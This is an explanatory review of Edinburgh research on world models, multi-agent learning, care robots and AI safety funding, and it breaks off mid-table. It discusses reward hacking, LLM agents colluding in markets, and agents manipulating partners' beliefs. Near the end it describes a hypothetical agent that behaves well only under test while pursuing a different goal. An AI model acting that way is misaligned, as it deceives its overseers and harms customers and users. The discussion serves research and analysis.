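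Many robots now practise in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Edinburgh and Stanford that includes Ramamoorthy, studies what happens when those predictions are wrong. The paper calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that would do better in the real environment. For example, a world model that underestimates how easily a cup spills might rank a policy of carrying it quickly above a slower one that would do better in a real kitchen.

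The team proved that exploitation of world models is essentially unavoidable when the robot can choose from a large set of policies. The same theory covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Certain conditions rule out reward hacking when the set of policies is finite, but the team found no equivalent conditions for world models. Under a looser definition of exploitation, they derived a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a robot can plan while still avoiding exploitation.

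The result also matters for testing because a simulator with a learned error model could rank two braking systems in the wrong order, even if it gave both a low crash rate.

In July 2026, the Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy presented RENEW, a method that tries to repair a world model with human help. People compare sequences of events generated by the model, and training then makes the model more likely to generate the ones they find realistic. Choosing sequences at random takes too many comparisons, so RENEW concentrates on situations where the model's predictions are most uncertain. In simple games and control problems, it reduced exploitation and needed fewer comparisons.

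The method relies on people being good at spotting impossible physics, such as a cup that passes through a table. They are less likely to notice that a simulated car stops two metres too soon, an error that could matter more for safety. RENEW looks for uncertainty, so it could also miss mistakes that the world model makes with high confidence.

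## Learning to act with other agents, including unfamiliar ones

A robot can pass every test in its simulator and then meet a partner that behaves unlike anything the simulator included. Before Stefano Albrecht left Edinburgh, his group worked both on agents that train together and on ad hoc teamwork with unfamiliar partners.

### Why training together is hard

Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in this table.

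| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | −25 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent chooses C | 10 | 0 | −25 |

The agents do best when one chooses A and the other chooses C. But at the start of training, each agent chooses roughly at random. Against a random partner, A gives an average reward of (−25 + 0 + 10) / 3 = −5, as does C, while B gives 0.67. Both agents therefore learn to prefer B. Once they have, B gives 2 and the other options give 0, so neither agent gains by changing alone.

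The value of choosing A depends on what the partner has learned. It is −5 with a beginner and 10 with a partner that reliably chooses C, so what an agent learned early in training can be wrong later. Assigning credit is also difficult, because when both agents receive −25, the number doesn't show whose choice was the mistake. This problem is much worse with ten agents.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), by four researchers at Edinburgh, compared nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, including this "penalty game". With the penalty at −25 or worse, every algorithm earned about 50 of a possible 250 points over 25 rounds, which is what two agents get by always choosing B. Without the penalty, choosing A earned 3.3 on average against a random partner, and all nine algorithms earned the full 250.

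The algorithms belong to three families. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the second family, each agent has a policy that uses only its own observations, and a second network, the critic, that helps to train it. The critic receives information from all the agents and estimates how well things are going, and the developers discard it after training. The third family, value decomposition, deals with credit directly by splitting the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. Its simplest member, VDN, assumes that the parts add up:

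$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(a_i)$$

Here *Q* is the team's expected reward when each agent *i* takes action *a*ᵢ. No such sum can represent the penalty game. Under the formula, the payoffs for A with C and C with A must have the same total as those for A with A and C with C, because both totals add the same four numbers. In the game, the first total is 20 and the second is −50. QMIX, a more flexible method, combines the parts with a neural network, but it requires each agent's own best action to be its part of the team's best plan.

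The other tasks were simulations. In one, predators had to catch a fleeing prey, and in another, a team fought battles in the video game StarCraft. The Edinburgh group also released two environments of its own. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food. Each agent and item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. In the warehouse environment, robots fetch requested shelves. They see only the squares next to them and earn a reward only when they complete a delivery.

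The table shows the team's results for two independent methods and a centrally trained counterpart of each. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a policy can change in one update, and MAPPO adds a shared critic. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | QMIX | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Catching prey | 22.2 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
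| StarCraft battle (MMM2) | 13.7 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, four agents, five items | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse, two robots | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 0.7 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Independent learning worked better than its reputation suggested, especially when agents could see everything or had little need to coordinate. Central training helped most when agents saw little and got in each other's way. In the warehouse task, the shared critic hardly helped two robots, because they rarely meet in the narrow aisles, but it raised the score by more than half with four robots, which often block each other.

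The comparison between the two halves of the table is less reliable. Q-learning and QMIX can reuse old experience and PPO can't, so the team gave the PPO methods ten times as many training steps, or 40 million instead of four million in the warehouse. Having fewer steps may partly explain the near-zero warehouse scores. It can't fully explain them, because the COMA method had 40 million steps and still scored only 1.2 with four robots.

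Papoudakis and colleagues also conclude that VDN and QMIX match or beat the other methods on most tasks outside the warehouse, but their figures don't support this for foraging. In the three tasks on the largest grid, VDN and QMIX collected 9% to 38% of the food, while the best method in each task collected 89% to 100%.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) built on the Edinburgh software. It found that many algorithms regarded as the best on StarCraft and simulated football may do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks.

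When rewards are rare, agents often learn at different speeds, and this can hold the slower ones back. For example, the first warehouse robot to learn to deliver takes most of the requests, so the others seldom earn a reward to learn from. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) presents a method in which every agent also learns from what the others did. Each agent weights another's action by its own probability of choosing that action, divided by the other agent's probability of choosing it. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the weight is 0.5. In one warehouse, four robots trained this way made 24.0 deliveries per run, compared with 13.8 for robots that learned only from their own experience and 9.5 for robots that all used one policy. The extra computation averaged less than 3%. The method needs agents with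 the same kinds of observations and actions. In StarCraft battles with a reward only at the end, the agents learned to run away instead of winning. Christianos and colleagues, all at Edinburgh, considered such methods not yet viable in the real world and warned that a model that works well isn't necessarily safe.

### Hypotheses about a partner

Training together is no help when the partner comes from another manufacturer, or is a person. In 2013 Albrecht and Ram Ramamoorthy introduced a method called HBA (Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination) for such cases. As Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, explain, a developer gives the agent a list of types, each a complete hypothesis about how a partner might behave. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type:

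$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) = \frac{L(H \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here *θ* is a type, *P*(*θ*) is its prior probability, and *H* is the history of the interaction. The likelihood *L* is the product of the probabilities that the type assigned to each action the partner took.

Suppose two robots keep meeting in a warehouse aisle. One robot starts by assuming that its partner is equally likely to be either of two types, one that gives way with a probability of 0.8 and one that gives way with a probability of 0.2. If the partner gives way once, the probability that it is the first type rises to 0.8. If it gives way twice, the likelihoods are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability that it is the first type is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. The robot then expects the partner to give way next time with a probability of 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about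 0.76.

HBA uses these predictions to plan. For each of its possible actions, it estimates the long-term reward with every type of partner and averages the results, weighted by the types' probabilities. Because a type is a full description of behaviour, the agent can predict what its partner will do in situations new to both. An algorithm that only counts past actions needs several observations of a situation before it can predict what the partner will do there.

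Multiplying probabilities permanently rules out any type that gives zero probability to an action the partner has taken, even if the partner later switches to that type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore tried adding the probabilities instead, with more weight on recent actions. In a foraging test where the partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, this version did as well as one that always knew the current type.

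The main foraging test had three players, eight items and a 10-by-10 grid. The list of types was deliberately wrong, because it contained players that could see the whole grid, while the real partners had limited sight or were learning. HBA still finished 83% of the games, compared with 73% to 75% for three other algorithms. In the games it finished, it earned two to three times as much per step as the other algorithms. Six people who each played the same 1,000 games finished all of them, and did better than a version of HBA that knew its partners' true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's much greater ability to plan.

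They also tested HBA with 427 visitors to a Royal Society exhibition in 2012. Each visitor played two matches of 20 rounds, one against HBA and one against a learning algorithm that counts actions, without knowing which was which. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won 53.7% and the other algorithm 44.0%.

The other game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. HBA's list of types included a player who always cooperates and one who copies the opponent's last move. HBA and the visitor cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds in 28% of the matches, which never happened with the other algorithm. HBA's average payoff was no higher, so the benefit went mainly to the visitors.

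When HBA plans, it accounts for how its moves will affect its partner's later ones, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe as manipulating the visitors' beliefs. Both sides benefited here, but an agent with a different reward could use the same ability against its partner.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose the robot in the aisle gives way at random, half the time. Neither type on the list is right, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between them. If the robot gives way in six of ten meetings, the first type is 16 times as likely as the second, and its probability is again 0.94. About three-quarters of the time, the agent ends up at least 94% sure of one wrong type or the other; the only exception is when the robot gives way exactly five times. IGP2, the planner that infers other drivers' goals, has the same weakness when the true goal isn't on its list.

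The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that these probabilities compare the types with one another and don't establish that any of them is correct. In the foraging test, for example, HBA often gave a high probability to a simple type that ignores other players when the partner was actually a learning algorithm. The mistake did little harm only because the learners had come to behave much like that type.

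In the exhibition data, the type HBA considered most likely for a visitor changed every five rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and every two and a half in rock-paper-scissors. Visitors may well have switched strategies that often, but the most likely type would also keep changing if they had a steady strategy that wasn't on HBA's list.

A developer can deal with the problem before any interaction by checking whether the list is good enough. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) defines an optimal list in a way that software can check. Alternatively, the agent can test its hypothesis during the interaction. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set out such a test in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019), having first published it in 2015.

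The agent uses its hypothesis to simulate many sequences of actions, then scores both these and the real sequence by how well they fit the hypothesis. One score divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the most likely action at that moment, and averages the results. If the real sequence's score would be very unusual among the simulated ones (a *p*-value below 0.01 in the experiments), the agent rejects the hypothesis.

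A partner of the first type would have about a 12% chance of giving way six times or fewer in ten meetings in the aisle, so a test of this kind wouldn't yet reject that type. Over 100 meetings, such a partner should give way about 80 times, so a count of 50 or 60 would be overwhelming evidence that the partner is not of that type. The test can therefore detect the error, but the agent may already have acted on it for some time.

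Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on partners whose action probabilities changed at random over time. It was often close to 100% accurate over 10,000 steps, even with 20 possible actions. But with a score that only compared how often each action occurred overall, the test rarely rejected a false hypothesis, because these random partners all use every action about equally often in the long run.

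With partners that adapt to the agent, the test usually accepted true hypotheses but also many false ones. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can't tell a partner who always cooperates from one who copies its last move, because the two differ only in how they respond to a defection. When the agent chose its actions at random, it exposed more of its partner's behaviour and the test became more accurate, especially for partners controlled by decision trees. The test remained fairly inaccurate for partners controlled by neural networks, some of which differed only slightly from the hypothesis.

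Random actions can have bad or even dangerous results, though. A self-driving car can't brake for no reason to see how the driver behind will react. In the most important situations, such as an emergency, the agent may have no safe way to test its hypothesis.

### Partners out of sight and teams that change

HBA also assumes that the agent can see what its partner does, but a warehouse robot that sees only the squares next to it usually can't. Ahmed and colleagues describe a method for this situation, local information agent modelling (LIAM), which learns to infer a partner's behaviour from the agent's own observations and actions.

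LIAM has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses what the agent has seen and done so far into a short list of numbers. During training, the decoder uses this list to reconstruct what the partner saw and did, which the developers can record in a simulator. The encoder therefore has to preserve any clue about the partner. For instance, if a shelf has disappeared in the last minute, another robot has probably taken it. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder or the partner's records. Its policy uses the encoder's numbers and its latest observation.

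In several simulated environments, the Edinburgh group found that LIAM modelled other agents reliably even when the agent using it saw very little. LIAM also doesn't need anyone to write down the types in advance. But it can only learn clues about the kinds of partner it trained with, so a new kind of partner could still mislead it. The error might be harder to notice than in HBA, because the encoder's numbers are harder for a developer to read than a list of types.

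Another of the group's methods, graph-based policy learning, is for teams whose members come and go. A network that expects information about exactly three teammates has no place for a fourth. Listing the value of every combination of actions also quickly becomes impractical, since five agents with five actions each have 3,125 combinations. The method instead represents the team as a graph, in which each agent is a point and lines connect the agents. In its usual form, such a graph gives the value of a combination as

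$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{j} Q_j(a_j)+\sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)$$

The first sum covers what each agent contributes alone, and the second covers what each pair contributes together. For the five agents, this takes 25 individual values and 250 pair values. When a teammate leaves, its terms drop out, and when one arrives, the same networks compute the new terms.

The agent controls only its own actions, so a second part of the system predicts what each teammate will do. Suppose a large item is worth 6 if a teammate helps collect it and nothing otherwise, while a small item is worth 3 to the agent alone. If the probability that the teammate will go to the large item is 0.7, joining is worth 4.2 on average, so the agent should go too. If it is 0.4, joining is worth only 2.4, so the agent should take the small item.

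Ahmed and colleagues report that agents trained this way coped better with changing teams, including combinations of teammates they had not met in training, than agents trained with other methods. However, a sum over pairs can't exactly represent a task that gives a reward only when three agents act together, such as lifting an item too heavy for two.

### Robots and simulated patients

The people a care robot helps differ in what they can do and how they like to be helped. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated care tasks for measuring how well robots handle these differences. A robot arm scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds a person, washes an arm or lifts a weak arm into place. A simple humanoid plays the patient and can help, for example by turning its head towards the spoon. Some humanoids have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement.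 Six of the nine researchers on the project were at Edinburgh, including Ramamoorthy, and two were at Honda's European research institute.

Each humanoid also has preferences about speed, force and how often the robot breaks contact and touches it again. For speed and force, the robot earns the full preference reward inside a chosen range and less outside it:

$$\text{Pref}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x_{\min}\le x\le x_{\max}\\[4pt] \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

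Here *c* is the middle of the range and *w* is half its width. The reward drops from 1 to 0.61 as soon as the robot leaves the range. With the default range of 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, moving at 0.16 earns 0.32 and moving at 0.20 earns 0.04.

To create the patients, the team trained 630 humanoid-robot pairs for each task and kept only the humanoids. Some pairs had developed habits specific to each other. In the scratching task, one robot in a sample of 32 pairs worked well only with its training partner.

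The team then trained a new robot with five of the humanoids and tested it with the other 625. Across the five tasks, robots using PPO did significantly worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. They could still carry out the task, and almost all of the loss came from failing to adjust to the new partners' preferences, such as how hard to press.

The simulator gave the robots each partner's preferred ranges, and how much each one mattered, as part of their input, so they didn't have to infer these preferences. The robots still failed to use the information properly when the values were new. A real patient couldn't usually state a preferred force in newtons, so a robot in a care home would have to infer the preference as well as act on it.

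However, the team had made the test hard on purpose by choosing the five training partners that cared most about speed, so the robots had little experience of other kinds of partner. The gap became much smaller when the team trained the robots with more partners or chose the partners at random. Hinckeldey and colleagues also tested only standard learning algorithms, not methods such as HBA or LIAM that try to model the partner. The result is a good reason to train care robots with varied partners, but it doesn't show that adapting to strangers is beyond current methods.

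The simulator's speed makes such training practical. A run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes, compared with roughly eight hours in an earlier simulator. The team gained this speed by building the bodies from simple rigid shapes and leaving out cloth and soft skin, an omission that matters for a robot that has to judge how hard to press on someone's arm.

### Fairness between unequal agents

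Partners with different owners may want different things as well as behave differently. One way to encourage cooperation between them is to build in a dislike of unequal rewards. For two agents, this "inequity aversion" changes agent *i*'s reward to

$$\hat r_i = r_i-\alpha\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\beta\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward and *e* is a running total of recent rewards that gives less weight to older ones. The number α sets the penalty for having less than the other agent, and β the penalty for having more.

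*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire when the agents' circumstances differ. Three of the five researchers, including Demir, list Edinburgh as an affiliation. The paper uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and always gets five extra years. The table gives years in prison as negative rewards, with the first prisoner's reward first.

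| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first prisoner cooperates, the second serves one year less by defecting. Inequity aversion makes defecting more attractive. With α set to 1 and single-round rewards used in place of running totals, the second prisoner's adjusted reward is −6 − 5 = −11 when both cooperate, because it is 5 behind, and −5 − 2 = −7 when only it defects, because it is then 2 behind. Defecting now gains it 4 instead of 1. The rule is meant to promote cooperation, but it gives the worse-off agent another reason to defect, since hurting the other prisoner narrows the gap between them.

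Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's reward with that agent's own best and worst results:

$$\hat e_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}}$$

The first prisoner's rewards range from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. When both cooperate, each scores 0.67, so there is no gap and no penalty. If the second defects while the first cooperates, the second scores 1 and the first scores 0. The second's adjusted reward is then −5 − β. If β is greater than 1, this is worse than the −6 it gets when both cooperate.

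The team also allowed larger penalties for agents whose actions affect others more, and had agents learn how others are doing from nearby agents instead of from a central record.

The experiments used two simulated games. In one, Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if enough are left nearby. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples.

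With a related method, which gives agents a target for how rewards should be shared, both groups fired equally often but the high earners were removed more often. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting the high earners to reduce the difference in rewards. Under the new rule, this difference between the groups disappeared, and the apples lasted longer than with the original version of either method. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins harms that player, both players learned to leave each other's coins alone.

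The new rule compares what each agent achieves with what it could have achieved, so it doesn't correct for unequal starting positions. A low earner that does as well as it can counts as fairly treated even if it receives a third of what others get for the same work. That may be sensible for robots with different jobs, but among people the main dispute is often whether the starting position is fair. The method also doesn't learn how much larger the penalty should be for more powerful agents, so someone has to decide this.

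The method also relies on honest reporting, because the agents estimate their best and worst results from their own experience and pass the scores on. If one developer trains all the agents, they will report the scores honestly, but another company's agent could gain by claiming to be doing badly.

### People and language-model agents

The exhibition is the best evidence here that these methods work with people, but it covered only two games with two or three possible moves. The visitors' average age was about 17, and each match was short. HBA's success there makes it plausible that a small list of types can be useful with strangers when the choices are simple. Such a list could not cover everything a patient might do, such as tensing up, changing their mind or saying "that hurts", and the Assistax robots never interacted with a person. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that trained humanoids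 don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

Agents in the games cooperated less when their rewards differed, and Demir and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did the same. Those experiments support their choice of problem, but nobody has yet shown that people would accept their solution.

The experiments didn't use language-model agents either, but two such agents from different companies face much the same problem as other unfamiliar partners. Some of the reasoning should carry over because it doesn't depend on the game. An agent that chooses among a fixed set of explanations for its partner's behaviour can become confident in a wrong one, whatever kind of agent its partner is. Watching a partner in ordinary situations also reveals little about what it would do in unusual ones.

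The algorithms will be harder to transfer. HBA needs the probability of every action under every type, which is easy to calculate for three moves in a game but very hard for an open-ended text task. Language-model agents can also talk, so two of them could solve the penalty game at once by agreeing who takes A and who takes C, a solution that none of the nine algorithms found. But an agent can be mistaken or lie, so its partner would still need to check whether it does what it said.

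Albrecht began working on such teams after the Edinburgh studies. A 2026 position paper on his group's *Publications* list, written with Jae Hee Lee and Anne Lauscher, calls for tests of ethical behaviour at the level of the single agent, the interaction and the whole system. It proposes a research agenda and doesn't report experiments.

*Rollout Cards*, a 2026 study by Charlie Masters, Ziyuan Liu and Albrecht, examines how researchers report results for AI agents. None of the 50 popular software collections they studied for training and testing agents reported how many runs had failed or been skipped alongside the main score. Changing only the reporting rules could shift a score by 20.9 percentage points and sometimes reversed the ranking of leading models. A useful test of language-model teams would include partners not used in development, as Assistax does with its humanoids, and count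 every failed run.

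## Projects presented as AI safety or alignment research

Language-model agents that talk to each other can agree on who does what, but they can also reach agreements that harm everyone else. Three Edinburgh researchers, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen, won a grant to study how agents behave in games from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. The institute calls this work AI safety. Researchers disagree about whether work on summaries, explanations and reliable vehicles should also be called AI safety.

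### A grant to study agents in games

The project, "Understanding and Improving the Behaviour of AI Agents in Competitive and Cooperative Games", belongs to a systemic safety programme that aims to make society more resilient as AI enters healthcare, transport and financial markets. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the programme drew more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations. Over 150 external reviewers reduced these to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the Institute chose 20. Each could receive up to £200,000.

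The programme takes a broad view of safety. Other awards went to studies of AI in judicial decisions, workers' skills, and models that can work out where a photograph was taken. Two more of the 20 projects have leaders at the University of Edinburgh, one on AI that guides investment and the other, shared with Glasgow, on smart wearable devices.

The Institute wanted the research on games to show how competition or collusion might emerge without designers intending it. Suppose two agents each control a power station with no running costs, and the price per unit is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If each agent maximises its own profit given the other's output, both produce 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both hold back to 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, at their customers' expense. Agents don't have to be programmed to hold back, and one trained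 to be cooperative might do so because cooperation is usually good.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate in two games when they had the opportunity. They note that companies are beginning to use such agents in electricity markets to manage generators, batteries and large buildings. The results depend on the prompt and the model, so they don't establish that agents would cooperate in a real market.

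Researchers also need a definition of collusion that doesn't require knowing what an agent intended, so *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses one based on the payoffs agents achieve. A stricter version also requires a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Holding back to 3 units fails that requirement in a single round, because an agent could raise its payoff to 20.25 by switching to 4.5 units. The paper tests only for the weaker version, since language-model agents don't necessarily play equilibria.

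The Institute expected the 20 projects to produce findings within a year. Neither its announcement nor *Grants*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 overview, names any papers from the Edinburgh team, but both date from early in the projects. They are evidence only of what the Institute wanted to find out.

### A language for world models

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another government funder, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove that systems are safe instead of relying on testing alone. Engineers first write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a specification, such as "the probability of a collision is below one in a million". A proof certificate then shows that a controller meets the specification in that world model, and a computer can check the certificate quickly. The Edinburgh team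 that used the Z3 solver on decision trees for driving had a similar aim on a much smaller scale.

Ohad Kammar of Edinburgh led one of the programme's theory projects, with Justus Matthiesen and Jesse Sigal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team set out to design a calculus (a small formal language with exact rules) for describing random processes. Other teams could then translate between it and their own languages.

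Standard probability theory makes this hard. The theory assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, which works well for quantities such as a vehicle's speed. But a world model may also need random functions. For example, a driver's behaviour is an unknown rule that turns each road situation into an action. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that the standard approach can't handle the collection of all well-behaved functions from numbers to numbers, because applying a function to a number falls outside the theory however one chooses the sets that have probabilities.

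Kammar's project used quasi-Borel spaces, which he and three colleagues had introduced in a 2017 paper, *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*. These begin with the permitted ways of generating a random outcome rather than with sets of outcomes. A quasi-Borel space is a set *X* together with a collection *M* of functions from the real numbers to *X*. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

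- It contains every constant function.
- If α is in *M* and *f* is a measurable function from real numbers to real numbers, then applying *f* and then α also gives a function in *M*.
- If one cuts the real line into a countable number of measurable pieces and uses a function from *M* on each piece, the combined function is in *M*.

Applying a function from *M* to a random real number gives a random member of *X*. If *X* is a set of driving rules, each function assigns a rule to every number, and *M* contains only those functions for which the driver's action depends measurably on the number and the road situation together. The theory therefore covers programs that pick a rule at random and apply it.

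The team also planned a notation that software could check for errors and track across versions, like code. It hoped to connect formalisms including imprecise probability, which uses a range when the exact figure is unknown, such as how often low sun will blind a camera.

ARIA wanted all the theory teams' work to lead to one dissertation-length definition of the languages. By September 2026, however, ARIA had labelled Kammar's project "Closed" in its *Funded projects* list, without giving a reason or naming any results. The label may mean only that the funding period had ended. ARIA gave it to seven of the 22 theory projects, including ones at Oxford and University College London.

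ARIA has also shifted the programme's emphasis towards showing that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, and it has been inviting applications on cybersecurity. That may have made some of the theory less urgent, but 15 of the theory projects were still active, and several were as abstract as Kammar's.

A certificate, like a failure rate from a simulator, covers only what the model includes. The theory teams therefore aimed to "soundly overapproximate" the world, meaning that their models should include everything the real system could do, even if they also allow things that could never happen. This is plausible for a machine with a limited job, but harder for a general-purpose assistant, where even the specification is hard to write.

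### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute also runs a fund specifically for alignment. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gives two priorities. These are to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to, and to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The institute considers current training and control methods likely to be insufficient for future systems, partly because small experiments already suggest that advanced AI could undermine its intended objectives.

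The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The largest was five times the ceiling for the games project.

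The announcement describes three of the 60 projects: one led by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one by economists at Yale and MIT, and one by physicists at Stanford. None of these is an Edinburgh project, but the School could have a grant among the other 57. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but later stated on its site for *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme that year was unlikely.

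AI Safety Hub Edinburgh, a local community group, is separate from the School.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to treating AI safety as mainly a matter of preventing human extinction. Gyevnar led Edinburgh's work on explaining a vehicle's decisions, and Kasirzadeh is at Carnegie Mellon University. They contributed equally to the paper.

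They think this framing excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk an important subject for research and policy. They claim that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe.

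To support this, they reviewed the published research. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with words about designing, deploying, operating or removing a system. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

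They sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The table runs from the least studied risk to the most studied.

| Risk | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that differ from those in training |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data |
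| Unsafe exploration | Harm done while an agent learns by trial and error |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that don't match human preferences |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, models that are slow to update |
| Lack of monitoring | Decisions nobody can explain, breaches of privacy |
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled examples, corrupted inputs |

The largest group of papers developed algorithms and tested them on data, for example to make a classifier cope with wrong labels. Simulations of safer agents were the next most common, followed by benchmarks and other ways of finding a system's weaknesses. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found relatively little real-world testing of robots, which is still a gap in Edinburgh's research on assistive robots.

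They compare each kind of work with an older branch of engineering. Controlling an agent within set limits resembles control theory, coping with noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and simulating an agent before release resembles training pilots in a flight simulator. On this view, the School's studies of rare crashes and its proofs about driving predictions are safety research in the ordinary sense.

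*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, had already defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Of respondents, 68% wanted the field to have higher priority, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey. The 2021 paper cautions that the two surveys' different definitions may explain some of the increase.

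The review's method partly determines its result, though. "Robust" was one of only three safety words in the search, so the search was bound to find many papers on robustness. The review required papers to be motivated by safe AI, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because many papers mention safety in their opening paragraph. The databases also left out most preprints and all posts on the online forums where much of the alignment debate takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed later experiments on whether models hide their reasoning.

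The review shows that many researchers had been working on the safety of existing systems under the name "AI safety". But the number of papers on a risk is weak evidence of how dangerous the risk is, or of whether the papers have reduced it.

### What a reliable system could still do

Critics of the broad definition can cite the same table, because the least studied category includes agents that resist correction or interfere with their rewards. If those are the most dangerous failures, the review shows that most work in the field addresses less dangerous ones.

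A system could be reliable in every way that the School's researchers measure and still be unsafe. For example, an agent might summarise documents accurately, cope with noisy data and give truthful explanations whenever it is under test, but have a different goal from its developers. It might behave well only until they trust it with a company's network. Robustness would make this worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more dependably. Standard measurements, such as entailment scores and crash rates, would not detect the problem.

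Research on reliability could also speed up the development of powerful AI without making it safer. People want models that hallucinate less and cars that can handle roundabouts, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems even without safety grants. A safety grant spent on them might add very little safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this argument with data in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separates the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores.

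They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both tests except that the top two change places, two of the differences are 1 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

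| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
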